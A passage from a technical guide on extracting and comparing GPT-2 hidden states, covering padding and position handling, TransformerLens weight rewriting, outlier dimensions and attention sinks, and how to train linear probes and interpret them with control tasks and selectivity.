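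GPT-2 can be run with or without `<|endoftext|>` at the start of the prompt, but the choice should be the same for all the hidden states being compared. Adding the token shifts every other token by one position and gives it one more token to attend to, so all the hidden states change. TransformerLens adds it by default, so comparing its output with that of Transformers requires either passing `prepend_bos=False` or adding the token in both.

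### Padding and position numbers

Batching sentences of different lengths requires padding the shorter ones. GPT-2 has no padding token, so people usually reuse the end-of-text token. They also pass an attention mask, a row of ones and zeros that stops the model from attending to the padding.

Hugging Face recommends padding on the right, and the code copied by TextFlint shows why. If the caller supplies no position numbers, the model counts from 0 at the left edge of the array and ignores the attention mask. Suppose "The keys to the cabinet" shares a batch with an eight-token sentence and gets three padding tokens on the left. "The" then gets the embedding for position 3 instead of position 0, and every state in the sentence changes, even though the mask hides the padding.

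In the same code, `generate()` does count positions from the mask, so one left-padded batch can produce different states depending on how the researcher runs the model. If left padding is unavoidable, a direct call needs explicit positions:

```python
mask = inputs["attention_mask"]
position_ids = (mask.cumsum(-1) - 1).clamp(min=0)
```

With right padding, the real tokens come first and can't attend to the padding after them, so their states are correct. The padding positions also have states that look like any others, so a researcher has to exclude them from averages and training sets. The index of the last real token is `mask.sum(-1) - 1`, not −1, which may be padding.

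Two forum posts describe a classifier trained on the output of DistilGPT-2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2. After an upgrade to version 4.48 or later of the transformers library, the classifier gave different scores for the same input. According to *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, the hidden states seemed to have changed only at masked positions. If so, the classifier must have been using the padding.

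The default attention code had changed in that upgrade. *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions* describes the same thing happening again with version 4.52.3, even though this time the author had explicitly selected the old attention code. The library's developers have little reason to keep values at masked positions stable. For a small study, running one sentence at a time avoids the problem.

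### Dropout, random weights and long texts

During training, dropout sets a random tenth of the values to zero at several points in GPT-2 and scales up the rest. The first point is right after the embeddings, so dropout can affect even state 0. `from_pretrained()` turns dropout off, but calling `model.train()` turns it back on, and `model.eval()` turns it off again. You can check that it's off by running the same sentence twice, which should give identical states.

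You can also extract states from an untrained model by mistake. `GPT2Model(config)` builds the architecture with random weights, and only `from_pretrained()` loads OpenAI's trained ones. The random model still returns 13 arrays of the correct shape, but checking whether the full model predicts sensible next tokens will catch the mistake.

GPT-2 has only 1,024 position embeddings, so longer texts have to be split. Splitting them into chunks that don't overlap leaves the tokens at the start of each chunk with little or no context, and puts a new token in the unusual first position each time. It is better to use overlapping windows. If windows of 1,024 tokens start every 512 tokens, and the researcher keeps only the second half of each window after the first, then every token beyond the first 512 has at least 512 tokens of context. The model processes most of the text twice, which is practical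 with GPT-2 small.

### Values that the list leaves out

The 13 arrays show the residual stream only between blocks. Each block computes other values that a study may need, and the same kind of hook can save them. In this table, k counts blocks from 0, and each hook goes on the input of the named module.

| Missing value | Numbers per token | Module in Hugging Face's code | Name in TransformerLens |
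|---|---|---|---|
| State between attention and MLP | 768 | `h[k].ln_2` | `blocks.k.hook_resid_mid` |
| Separate head outputs | 12 × 64 | `h[k].attn.c_proj` | `blocks.k.attn.hook_z` |
| MLP neurons | 3,072 | `h[k].mlp.c_proj` | `blocks.k.mlp.hook_post` |
| Raw output of block 12 | 768 | `ln_f` | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` |

The head outputs here are the 64-number vectors from each head before the block combines them. Multiplying a head's vector by that head's 64 rows of the combining matrix gives what the head adds to the residual stream.

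In TransformerLens, `model.run_with_cache(tokens)` returns the scores and all these values, and `cache["resid_mid", 5]` retrieves the middle state of the sixth block. In the demonstration notebook, a 33-token text produces a 12 × 33 × 33 array of attention weights for the first block, with one grid for each head.

nnsight keeps Hugging Face's module names. Inside a `with model.trace(text):` block, the line `mid = model.transformer.h[5].ln_2.input.save()` saves the same middle state. Because nnsight runs Hugging Face's own model, its values should agree with those in the list of 13.

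### How TransformerLens changes the vectors

TransformerLens's hidden states may differ from the original GPT-2's, even with identical tokens, because its older loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, rewrites the model's weights by default. The rewritten model gives the same next-token probabilities, up to rounding, but some of its internal values are different.

The change that affects hidden states is the centring of everything that writes to the residual stream. TransformerLens adjusts the embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs so that the 768 numbers in each vector they add have a mean of zero. Predictions stay the same because every block, and the final unembedding, receives the stream through a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean anyway. For states 0 to 11, the relation is simple:

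**TransformerLens vector = Transformers vector − the mean of its 768 numbers**

Centring can change similarity measures a lot. The vectors (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. After centring they become (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1), with a similarity of −0.5. This example exaggerates the effect because the mean makes up an unusually large part of these short vectors. Even so, a similarity from one library isn't comparable with a similarity from the other.

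Three other default changes leave the residual stream alone but affect values around it:

- TransformerLens moves each LayerNorm's gains and offsets into the weights that follow. The output of its final LayerNorm is therefore only the standardised vector, not state 12.
- It centres the unembedding, which shifts all the scores at a position by the same amount. The probabilities don't change, but individual logits do.
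- It moves the offsets of the attention values into the attention step's output offset. This changes the output of each head but not what the attention step as a whole adds, up to the centring.

These changes simplify the algebra of circuits, and a study that uses only TransformerLens can keep them. They cause problems when someone trains a probe or sparse autoencoder on vectors from one library and applies it to vectors from the other. `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing` loads the original weights. The wrapper introduced in version 3.0 also leaves them unchanged unless the user turns on its compatibility mode, so an old script and a new one can store different vectors for the same sentence.

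### Storage

At 32-bit precision (four bytes per number), all 13 hidden states for one token take 13 × 768 × 4 = 39,936 bytes, or about 40 GB for a million tokens. A single state takes 768 × 4 = 3,072 bytes per token, or about 3 GB per million.

Other choices take much more storage. All the MLP activations of GPT-2 small take up 147 GB per million tokens, and the 49 hidden states of GPT-2 XL take up 314 GB. Attention weights grow with the square of the text's length, and a single text of 1,024 tokens produces about 600 MB.

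Many studies need only a fraction of this. A test of whether GPT-2 represents the number of a subject may need only the hidden states of each phrase's last token, which take 400 MB for 10,000 phrases at all 13 depths. Storing the numbers at 16-bit precision halves the space required, and the rounding errors are usually too small to matter for a probe.

Memory can run out before disk space does, because `output_hidden_states=True` keeps all 13 arrays until the run ends. For a batch of 32 texts of 1,024 tokens each, these arrays take up 1.3 GB. If the study uses only the last entry, `out.last_hidden_state` provides it without the option. In *perf*, ciaoyizhen proposed this substitution for a Hugging Face program that scores answers. If the study uses only the output of one intermediate block, a hook on that block saves the same memory.

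Researchers should save the vectors with their token IDs, positions and source texts, along with the library version. Without these, nobody can later tell whether an odd vector belongs to a padding token, the first token of a chunk or an ordinary token.

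## Correcting for a few oversized dimensions before comparing states

Researchers often start by checking which stored hidden states are similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In GPT-2, the raw cosine similarity is misleading because a few of the 768 coordinates have much larger values than the rest.

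The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate it is 0. Euclidean distance handles this pair better because the shared 100 cancels out. But if the first coordinate ranged from 90 to 110 across tokens, its differences would outweigh those in the other two.

### Anisotropy

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, ran sentences through GPT-2 small and two other models and measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words. This average, called anisotropy, would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

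A similarity therefore means little without a baseline. Suppose the states of "dog" in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If random pairs of words average 0.99, the occurrences of "dog" are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average at each layer, estimated from 1,000 sampled words. After this adjustment, two uses of the same word seemed to have almost nothing in common in GPT-2's last layer. Later work traced most of that result to a handful of coordinates.

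### Three coordinates out of 768

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it's easy to see where it comes from. For states u and v, coordinate i contributes:

**uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)**

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs, drawn from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia in 128-token stretches. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total. They called the few coordinates that dominate the total "rogue dimensions". They then removed the top contributors, recomputed every similarity, and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the new ones explained.

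| GPT-2 layer | Average cosine | Shares of the top three dimensions | Variance explained without the top one | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 5.4%, 5.1%, 5.1% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 35.1%, 23.7%, 14.8% | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 27.5%, 26.9%, 26.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 76.3%, 13.1%, 7.8% | 0.819 | 0.232 |

At layer 12, three dimensions account for 97% of the average similarity. The other 765 explain only 23% of the variance, so removing the three would almost completely change a list of the most similar pairs. The published figures for removing five dimensions are identical to those for removing three, at every layer of all four transformers tested. This is probably a copying error, so it's unclear whether the last column describes removing three dimensions or five.

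With five dimensions removed, anisotropy stayed below 0.25 at every layer, and even in the last layer, hidden states for the same word were clearly more alike than those for random words. This contradicts the earlier view that word identity nearly vanishes in the last layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel don't say whether their layer 12 is taken before or after the final LayerNorm. Because they used Hugging Face's models, it is almost certainly state 12, which is normalised. The final LayerNorm's gains may therefore explain part of the jump between layers 11 and 12, including the change from three equal contributors to one dominant one.

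You can compute the contributions without sampling pairs. For two independently drawn states, the expected contribution of coordinate i is the square of that coordinate's mean across states scaled to length 1:

```python
# X: one row per token, all from the same depth
U = X / X.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
contribution = U.mean(0) ** 2
anisotropy = contribution.sum()
print(anisotropy, (contribution / anisotropy).topk(5))
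```

Low anisotropy does not guarantee that similarities reflect the whole vector. A coordinate that swings between −100 and 100 with a mean near zero adds almost nothing to the average cosine similarity, but it largely determines which pairs look similar.

### The state at the first position

Some of the largest values belong to a single token in each text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that any two states at position 0 had a mean similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were. For tokens at other positions the mean was 0.623. (The second figure is hard to reconcile with their layer-by-layer averages, which come to about 0.53 over the same depths, so treat it as approximate.)

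*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the cause in GPT-2 small. The MLP in the first block turns the position embedding for position 0 into a vector with extreme values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These values stay in the residual stream. In later blocks, they give the first token's key a high score against the learned offset in every query, so later tokens attend to the first position regardless of which token is there, a pattern called an attention sink.

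The evidence comes from changing the model while it ran on 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code. Normally, tokens in the second half of each text put 56% of their attention on the first position, averaged over blocks 4 to 11. Replacing the first position's embedding with the second's reduced this to 2%, but blanking the first token's word embedding changed nothing. Removing the three coordinates' influence on the keys reduced it to 37%, and removing that of three random coordinates had no effect. The three coordinates are therefore part of the cause, but something else must also contribute.

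Single values this extreme are called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them loosely as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median in their hidden state. The paper reports them only on the starting token in GPT-2, but also on full stops or line breaks in some other models. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four such values to zero cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average value did no harm, so the model seems to use them as constants. The researchers also trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head. It didn't develop massive activations, and it predicted text equally well. Heads apparently need some constant to attend to, and the first token is the only one present in every text.

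An attention sink doesn't prove that the hidden states contain massive activations, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that changing a model's normalisation can suppress the massive activations without removing the sinks.

The first token in each text can still distort a whole analysis. In 128-token stretches, about 1.6% of random pairs contain exactly one first-position state. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their removal test with Euclidean distance, this time removing the dimensions with the highest variance. At layer 9, distances computed without the top dimension still explained 99% of the variance in the original distances, but without the top three they explained 0.2%. This is probably because the two states in those few pairs are thousands of units apart, while the states in all other pairs are much closer. First-position states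 have huge values in three dimensions, so removing only one of these dimensions has little effect.

### Vectors get longer with depth

The other tokens' states also grow. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages GPT-2 small's states for each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a large text sample. It then compares the length of the overall mean vector with the typical distance of a token's average state from that mean.

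| After block | Length of the mean vector | Typical distance from it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 67.9 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |

One plausible reason for the growth is that each block works on a normalised copy of the stream, so as the running sum gets longer, a block must add a larger vector to change the sum's direction noticeably. Because of the growth, a Euclidean distance of 50 means something different after block 2 than after block 11, so distances from different depths are comparable only after rescaling, for example by the typical distance at each depth.

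The table also shows that GPT-2's states become more alike at layer 12, even without the final LayerNorm. Adler and colleagues collected their statistics with TransformerLens, whose last residual stream state is the raw h(12). With a ratio of 0.30, the average cosine between two tokens' mean states there should be roughly 1 / (1 + 0.30²), or 0.92, compared with about 0.82 after block 11.

### Large coordinates and the model's predictions

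In GPT-2's last layer, the three dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had a negligible share of the influence on predictions, so raw cosine can misrepresent what the model uses. Timkey and van Schijndel found this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

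A large coordinate can make all states look alike without favouring any token. Suppose that a coordinate of the final state is always 100 and that every token's unembedding vector has 0.2 in that place. The coordinate then adds 20 to all 50,257 scores, and the softmax gives the same probabilities as it would without it.

Rogue dimensions can still matter to a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel note that zeroing them often changes predictions more than zeroing ordinary dimensions does. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* reports that zeroing outliers has a large effect on the loss. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that in many newer models, outlier dimensions in the last layer help predict frequent words.

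Part of the disagreement may come from where the zeroing happens. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates through LayerNorm's gains and offsets, which leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Zeroing a huge value in the residual stream also shrinks the standard deviation that the next LayerNorm divides by, which rescales every other coordinate. Leaving rogue dimensions out of a similarity calculation is therefore safe, but deleting them from the running model is a separate experiment with its own side effects.

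### The same problem in newer models

Choosing a newer model doesn't avoid these problems. Adler and colleagues wanted to predict how each token's average state changes from layer to layer, using only average attention patterns and the model's weights. Before computing any similarity, they centred the states by subtracting the mean vector. In an additional analysis, they fixed the oversized dimensions at their average values during the prediction. They counted a dimension as oversized if its typical size at some layer was more than 15 times that layer's median.

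| Model | Dimensions fixed | Width | Agreement with the true final states, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 768 | 0.76, 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 2,304 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 3,072 | 0.60, 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 4,096 | 0.72, 0.71 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 53 | 5,120 | 0.72, 0.82 |

All five models had oversized dimensions, which made up about 1% of the width or less. Correcting for them helped in three models and slightly hurt in the two Llamas, where the prediction went wrong for another reason. The first position also received much of the attention in every model, from 40% in GPT-2 and Gemma to 65% in the Llamas. The 40% is lower than the 56% above because it averages over all layers and a different set of tokens.

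### Remedies and what they discard

The simplest correction is to exclude position 0. This removes none of the text if a start token occupies that position, but the other tokens' states still have a high average similarity.

Centring removes whatever all states at one depth have in common. (TransformerLens's centring is different, because it works within each vector and not across tokens.) Centring doesn't help with a coordinate that varies a lot, as four made-up states show:

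| State | Original | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (110, 1, 0) | (10, 0.5, −0.5) | (1, 1, −1) |
| B | (90, 1, 0) | (−10, 0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| C | (110, 0, 1) | (10, −0.5, 0.5) | (1, −1, 1) |
| D | (90, 0, 1) | (−10, −0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1, 1) |

A and B agree in two of the three coordinates, while A and C agree only in the first. After centring, however, A and C have a similarity of 0.99, and A and B have a similarity of −0.99. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens, which raises the similarity of A and B to 0.33 and lowers that of A and C to −0.33.

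GPT-2's last layer behaves like this example. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the remedies by comparing the models' similarities with people's ratings of 4,577 word pairs, averaging each word's states over at least 200 sentences. Subtracting the mean helped at most depths but not in GPT-2's last layer, where one to three dimensions still dominated the similarities. Removing the top principal components (the directions in which the states vary most) as well didn't fix that layer, however many they removed. Standardising improved agreement with the ratings at every layer of GPT-2, and the late layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones.

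Comparing ranks is an alternative that needs no reference sample. It replaces each of the 768 values in a state with its rank within that state, then correlates the two states' ranks. It also improved agreement at every layer, though often by less than standardising did.

| Remedy | What it discards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding position 0 | The first token of each text | Dimensions that are large for every token |
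| Centring | The average state at that depth | Dimensions with high variance |
| Removing the top few dimensions | Everything those dimensions represent | The number to remove is a judgement call |
| Standardising | The original relative sizes of the dimensions | Noise in a nearly constant dimension counts as much as any signal |
| Comparing ranks | All sizes, leaving only the order | Rogue dimensions nearly always take the top or bottom ranks |

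Standardising after excluding position 0 is a reasonable default for GPT-2. But it treats the 768 coordinates as the natural units of the space, which nothing in the architecture justifies, and its result depends on the text used to compute the means and standard deviations. All the groups being compared need to share one reference sample at each depth, because standardising each group with its own mean removes the average difference between them.

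Another option is Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. A difference of 50 in one coordinate then counts as much as differences of 1 in fifty others, whereas Euclidean distance squares the differences, so it would count as much as differences of 1 in 2,500 others. Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022), in *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, used Manhattan distance to study sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "When the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle". They compared the hidden states for this sentence with those for a version with a comma after "scratched". Even after centring the states, they found that Manhattan distances varied less than cosine similarities, which they attributed to rogue dimensions. Lower variability alone doesn't show that a measure is more accurate, but their explanation fits the example of A, B, C and D.

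Training a probe is less sensitive to all this, because the probe can learn a small weight for a large coordinate.

### Checking that a conclusion survives

Suppose a researcher wants to show that GPT-2's state for " cabinet" differs between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and that the difference reflects the number of the subject. Across many such phrases, states with the same subject number should be more alike than states with different numbers. These checks would make the result more convincing:

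1. Report the average similarity of random pairs at the same depth. A gap between 0.97 and 0.96 may be large or trivial, depending on how much random pairs vary.
2. List the top five contributors to the similarity, remove them and see whether the gap remains.
3. Repeat the comparison with standardised states and with ranks. These discard different information, so an effect that appears in both is unlikely to come from the correction.
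4. Match the groups for position and punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to position 0. The two phrases above have the same number of tokens, but a set with longer plural phrases could produce a gap that has nothing to do with grammar.
5. For any claim about a trend across depth, use the raw h(12) and see whether the trend is still there without the last state.

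If the gap appears with raw cosine but disappears after standardising, a few coordinates produced it. Plotting their values against position and token type will often show what they respond to. If the gap appears only after standardising, it may reflect a real signal spread over many small coordinates, or noise that the correction amplified. Repeating the measurement on new phrases, with the original means and standard deviations, can help distinguish the two.

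## Training a probe and checking what its score means

To find out whether GPT-2's hidden states contain information about a particular property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a state while the model's weights stay fixed. A probe trains in seconds, but its score takes longer to interpret because it can do well just by recognising words or memorising its training examples.

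A probe can be trained to detect grammatical subjects. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the subject is "keys", not "cabinet". Riemenschneider's class exercise uses 1,000 sentences from the English Web Treebank, a corpus with each word's grammatical role marked. It trains a logistic regression to separate words labelled "nsubj" (nominal subject) from all others, and holds out a random 20% of the data for testing. The exercise plots the scores for all 13 hidden states alongside a random baseline.

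### A linear probe on one state

Logistic regression gives the probability that a word with hidden state h is a subject:

**p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)**

For GPT-2 small, w has 768 weights and b is a single number, so the probe has 769 parameters. The probability is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. Training adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The finished probe uses only a state's position along the direction w.

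A probe this simple can still memorise its training data. With 769 parameters, it can fit any labels on up to 769 examples, unless some of the points happen to line up. With 1,538 examples, it can still perfectly fit about half of all possible labellings. A probe therefore needs either many more examples than that or a strong penalty on its weights, and its score on the training data means very little.

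In the code below, `H[k]` holds one row of 768 numbers per word from state k, `y` holds the labels, and `sent` holds each word's sentence number. All are NumPy arrays.

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.metrics import f1_score
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupShuffleSplit
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

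split = GroupShuffleSplit(n_splits=1, test_size=0.2, random_state=0)
train, test = next(split.split(H[0], y, groups=sent))

for k in range(13):
    probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                          LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=2000))
    probe.fit(H[k][train], y[train])
    guess = probe.predict(H[k][test])
    print(k, f1_score(y[test], guess, average="macro"))
```

A smaller `C` means a stronger penalty. It's best to choose `C` using part of the training set, and to choose the hidden state the same way, because the highest of 13 test scores is partly due to luck.

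English sentences often begin with their subject, so without a start token many subjects would fall in GPT-2's unusual first position. The treebank labels subjects of passive verbs separately, as "nsubj:pass", so "keys" in "The keys were lost" counts as a non-subject unless the researcher merges that label with "nsubj".

Some people use principal component analysis to reduce the number of dimensions in the states before probing, which is risky with GPT-2. Li and Subramani (*Model Internal Sleuthing*, 2025) found that very few components explain most of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers, because of the oversized dimensions. Keeping only enough components to explain 90% of the variance could therefore discard the property under study.

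### Scoring a rare label

Most words aren't subjects. If a test set has 5,000 words and 400 of them are subjects, a classifier that always answers "no" is 92% accurate, and a trained probe has to score higher than this majority baseline.

Macro F1 shows the failure because it gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. It is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, each calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a given label, precision is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are right, and recall is the share of the words with that label that the probe finds.

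| Probe | Accuracy | F1 for subjects | F1 for the rest | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 92% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Finds 300 of the 400 subjects, with 100 false alarms | 96% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

With 400 subjects, a recall of 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring states may be noise.

### Splitting by sentence and by word

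If a random split assigns individual words to the training and test sets, nearly every test word will have neighbours from its own sentence in the training set. Hidden states from the same sentence share information about it, so the test is easier than it should be. The code above puts each sentence entirely in one set. Keeping whole documents together is safer, because names and topics recur within them.

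Splitting the data by sentence still leaves the same words in both the training and test sets. "I" and "he" are nearly always subjects, and a probe can simply memorise this. Passing the lower-cased words as `groups` instead keeps every occurrence of a word in the same set, so the probe has to generalise to new words. Pronouns should have a separate score even then, because forms like "he" and "him" show their grammatical role without any context.

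### What the word alone gives away

State 0 contains only the token and its position, so the probe's score there is a baseline, and only improvement over it can be attributed to context. Subjects tend to come early in a sentence, so position alone may help the probe, and it's worth running another probe on the token embedding without the position embedding.

The plots in Riemenschneider's exercise show a score for each state, but a larger study has exact figures for related properties. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, including GPT-2 small, for a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its lexeme (the dictionary word, such as "walk" for "walked"). They used linear regression with a penalty and took the last token of any split word. These are GPT-2 small's accuracies on English:

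| Relative depth | State | Inflection | Lexeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.939 | 0.840 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.948 | 0.737 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.971 | 0.671 |
| 75% | 9 | 0.956 | 0.618 |
| 100% | 12 | 0.909 | 0.530 |

A probe can already decode inflection with 94% accuracy before any block has run, so the 97% score at state 6 is much weaker evidence of what the blocks contribute than it seems. The blocks do help, cutting errors by about half by state 6, from 6.1% to 2.9%. By state 12, accuracy is lower than at the start. This may be because the last states have to favour the next word over the current one, though the probe can't confirm this.

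When a probe identifies grammatical subjects, its average accuracy over all words can hide the layer where context starts to matter. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained small neural networks to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind. They then split the test nouns by whether the word alone suggested the right answer, as it does in "The chef chopped the onion", or the wrong one, as in "The onion chopped the chef". The probes were accurate from the earliest layers on the easy nouns, but only in later layers on the misleading ones. GPT-2 and BERT behaved similarly.

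Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested whether the probes had merely learned that subjects come early. They shuffled the words, moving none by more than two places. Accuracy on the misleading nouns fell to near chance, even though a noun's rough position in the sentence was still available.

Some researchers try to remove the word's identity instead of measuring its effect. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) subtracts state 0 from each later state before training its syntax probes. This removes the original embedding, but a block may have added its own copy of the word's identity to the later state, so the state 0 baseline is still useful.

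Another option is to run each word through the model without its sentence and probe the hidden states at every layer. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) did this for sentence structure. Linear probes still scored moderately well at every layer of GPT-2, while their scores on BERT fell with depth. With GPT-2, this test needs a start token, or every word will be in the first position.

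A sweep across layers can also produce a flat accuracy curve. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), linear probes on GPT-2 small and medium could detect whether a subject was singular or plural from early layers on, and their accuracy stayed at its ceiling in later layers. A curve like that doesn't show which layers the model relies on, but interventions can test that.

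### Comparing with an untrained GPT-2

A probe may also succeed because of the architecture rather than anything GPT-2 learned. Repeating the study on a GPT-2 with random weights tests this. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, made this comparison for GPT-2 small, using logistic regression on the last layer. Their tasks included identifying semantic roles (a phrase's part in an event, such as who did it) and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing).

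| Task | Trained GPT-2 | Random weights | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.6% | 38.8% | 12.6% |
| Semantic role | 77.4% | 48.0% | 33.4% |
| Coreference | 81.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

The random model beats the majority baseline on part of speech by a wide margin. Its embeddings are meaningless, but each token still has its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to nouns. The coreference row shows why the majority baseline matters, because a score of 81% sounds good but is only three points better than always giving the most common answer.

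A stricter version keeps GPT-2's trained embeddings and randomises only the blocks. The difference in probe scores then reflects only what the trained blocks learned to do with context. For subjects, this comparison is more informative because the embeddings already contain much of what a probe needs.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random weights change the model. A control task keeps the model and changes the labels, to measure how much the probe could have memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method, and Barez and colleagues still recommended it in November 2026. For subjects, it works like this:

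1. Draw a random label for each distinct word, keeping the proportions of the real labels. "Cabinet" might become a "subject" and "dog" a "non-subject".
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe with the same settings on these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

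Nothing in the grammar can help with the control labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label.

Suppose half the nouns in a test set are subjects and half are objects. A linear probe scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 20 points. A larger probe scores 91% and 88%, for a selectivity of 3 points. If 80% of the test nouns also occur in the training set, a probe that memorised every training label would score about 90% on the control task (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%). The larger probe is close to that limit, so its extra point on the real task is poor evidence about GPT-2.

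The balanced test set matters because, with 8% subjects, always answering "no" would score about 92% on the control labels too, which would limit selectivity to a few points. The split between training and test sets also matters because if no word occurs in both, the control task is impossible by design, and selectivity only measures how far the probe is above chance.

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, and Li and colleagues later ran a control task on GPT-2 small. Both studies probed for part of speech. The MLP probes here are small neural networks with one or two layers.

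| Model and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 small, linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-2 small with random weights, linear | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |

The linear probe's control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. It drops from 48.8% to 35.8% when the same probe is used on GPT-2 with random weights. Li and colleagues see this as a flaw in the method, because control accuracy is supposed to reflect only what the probe can learn. A milder reading is that selectivity describes the probe and the hidden states together, and that trained states make words easier to recognise.

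Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input words, so the probe may have relied more on word identity there, and its higher accuracy may not mean that the layer represents part of speech better. Comparing probes across GPT-2's layers raises the same problem at the lower hidden states.

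Selectivity can also mislead when the property is close to word identity. Li and Subramani found near-zero selectivity for lexemes and concluded that surface correlations explained most of the high accuracy. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real and control tasks require almost the same thing of the probe, and low selectivity was practically guaranteed.

The random labels should follow whatever shortcut the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks whether its probes rely on position. The probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed, and transplants succeed more often when the state comes from early in the reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels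 among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they had learned more than position. The same shuffle would suit the subject probe, since subjects also tend to appear early.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts labels, but not how much data it needed to learn to do so. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, capture both in one score by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. A sender has the hidden states and the labels, a receiver has only the states, and the score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

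In their simpler version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of t₁ labels has no probe to help it, so with K possible labels it costs t₁ log₂ K bits. Both sides then train identical probes on everything sent so far and use them to encode the next block:

**L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label), each p coming from a probe trained on the earlier blocks**

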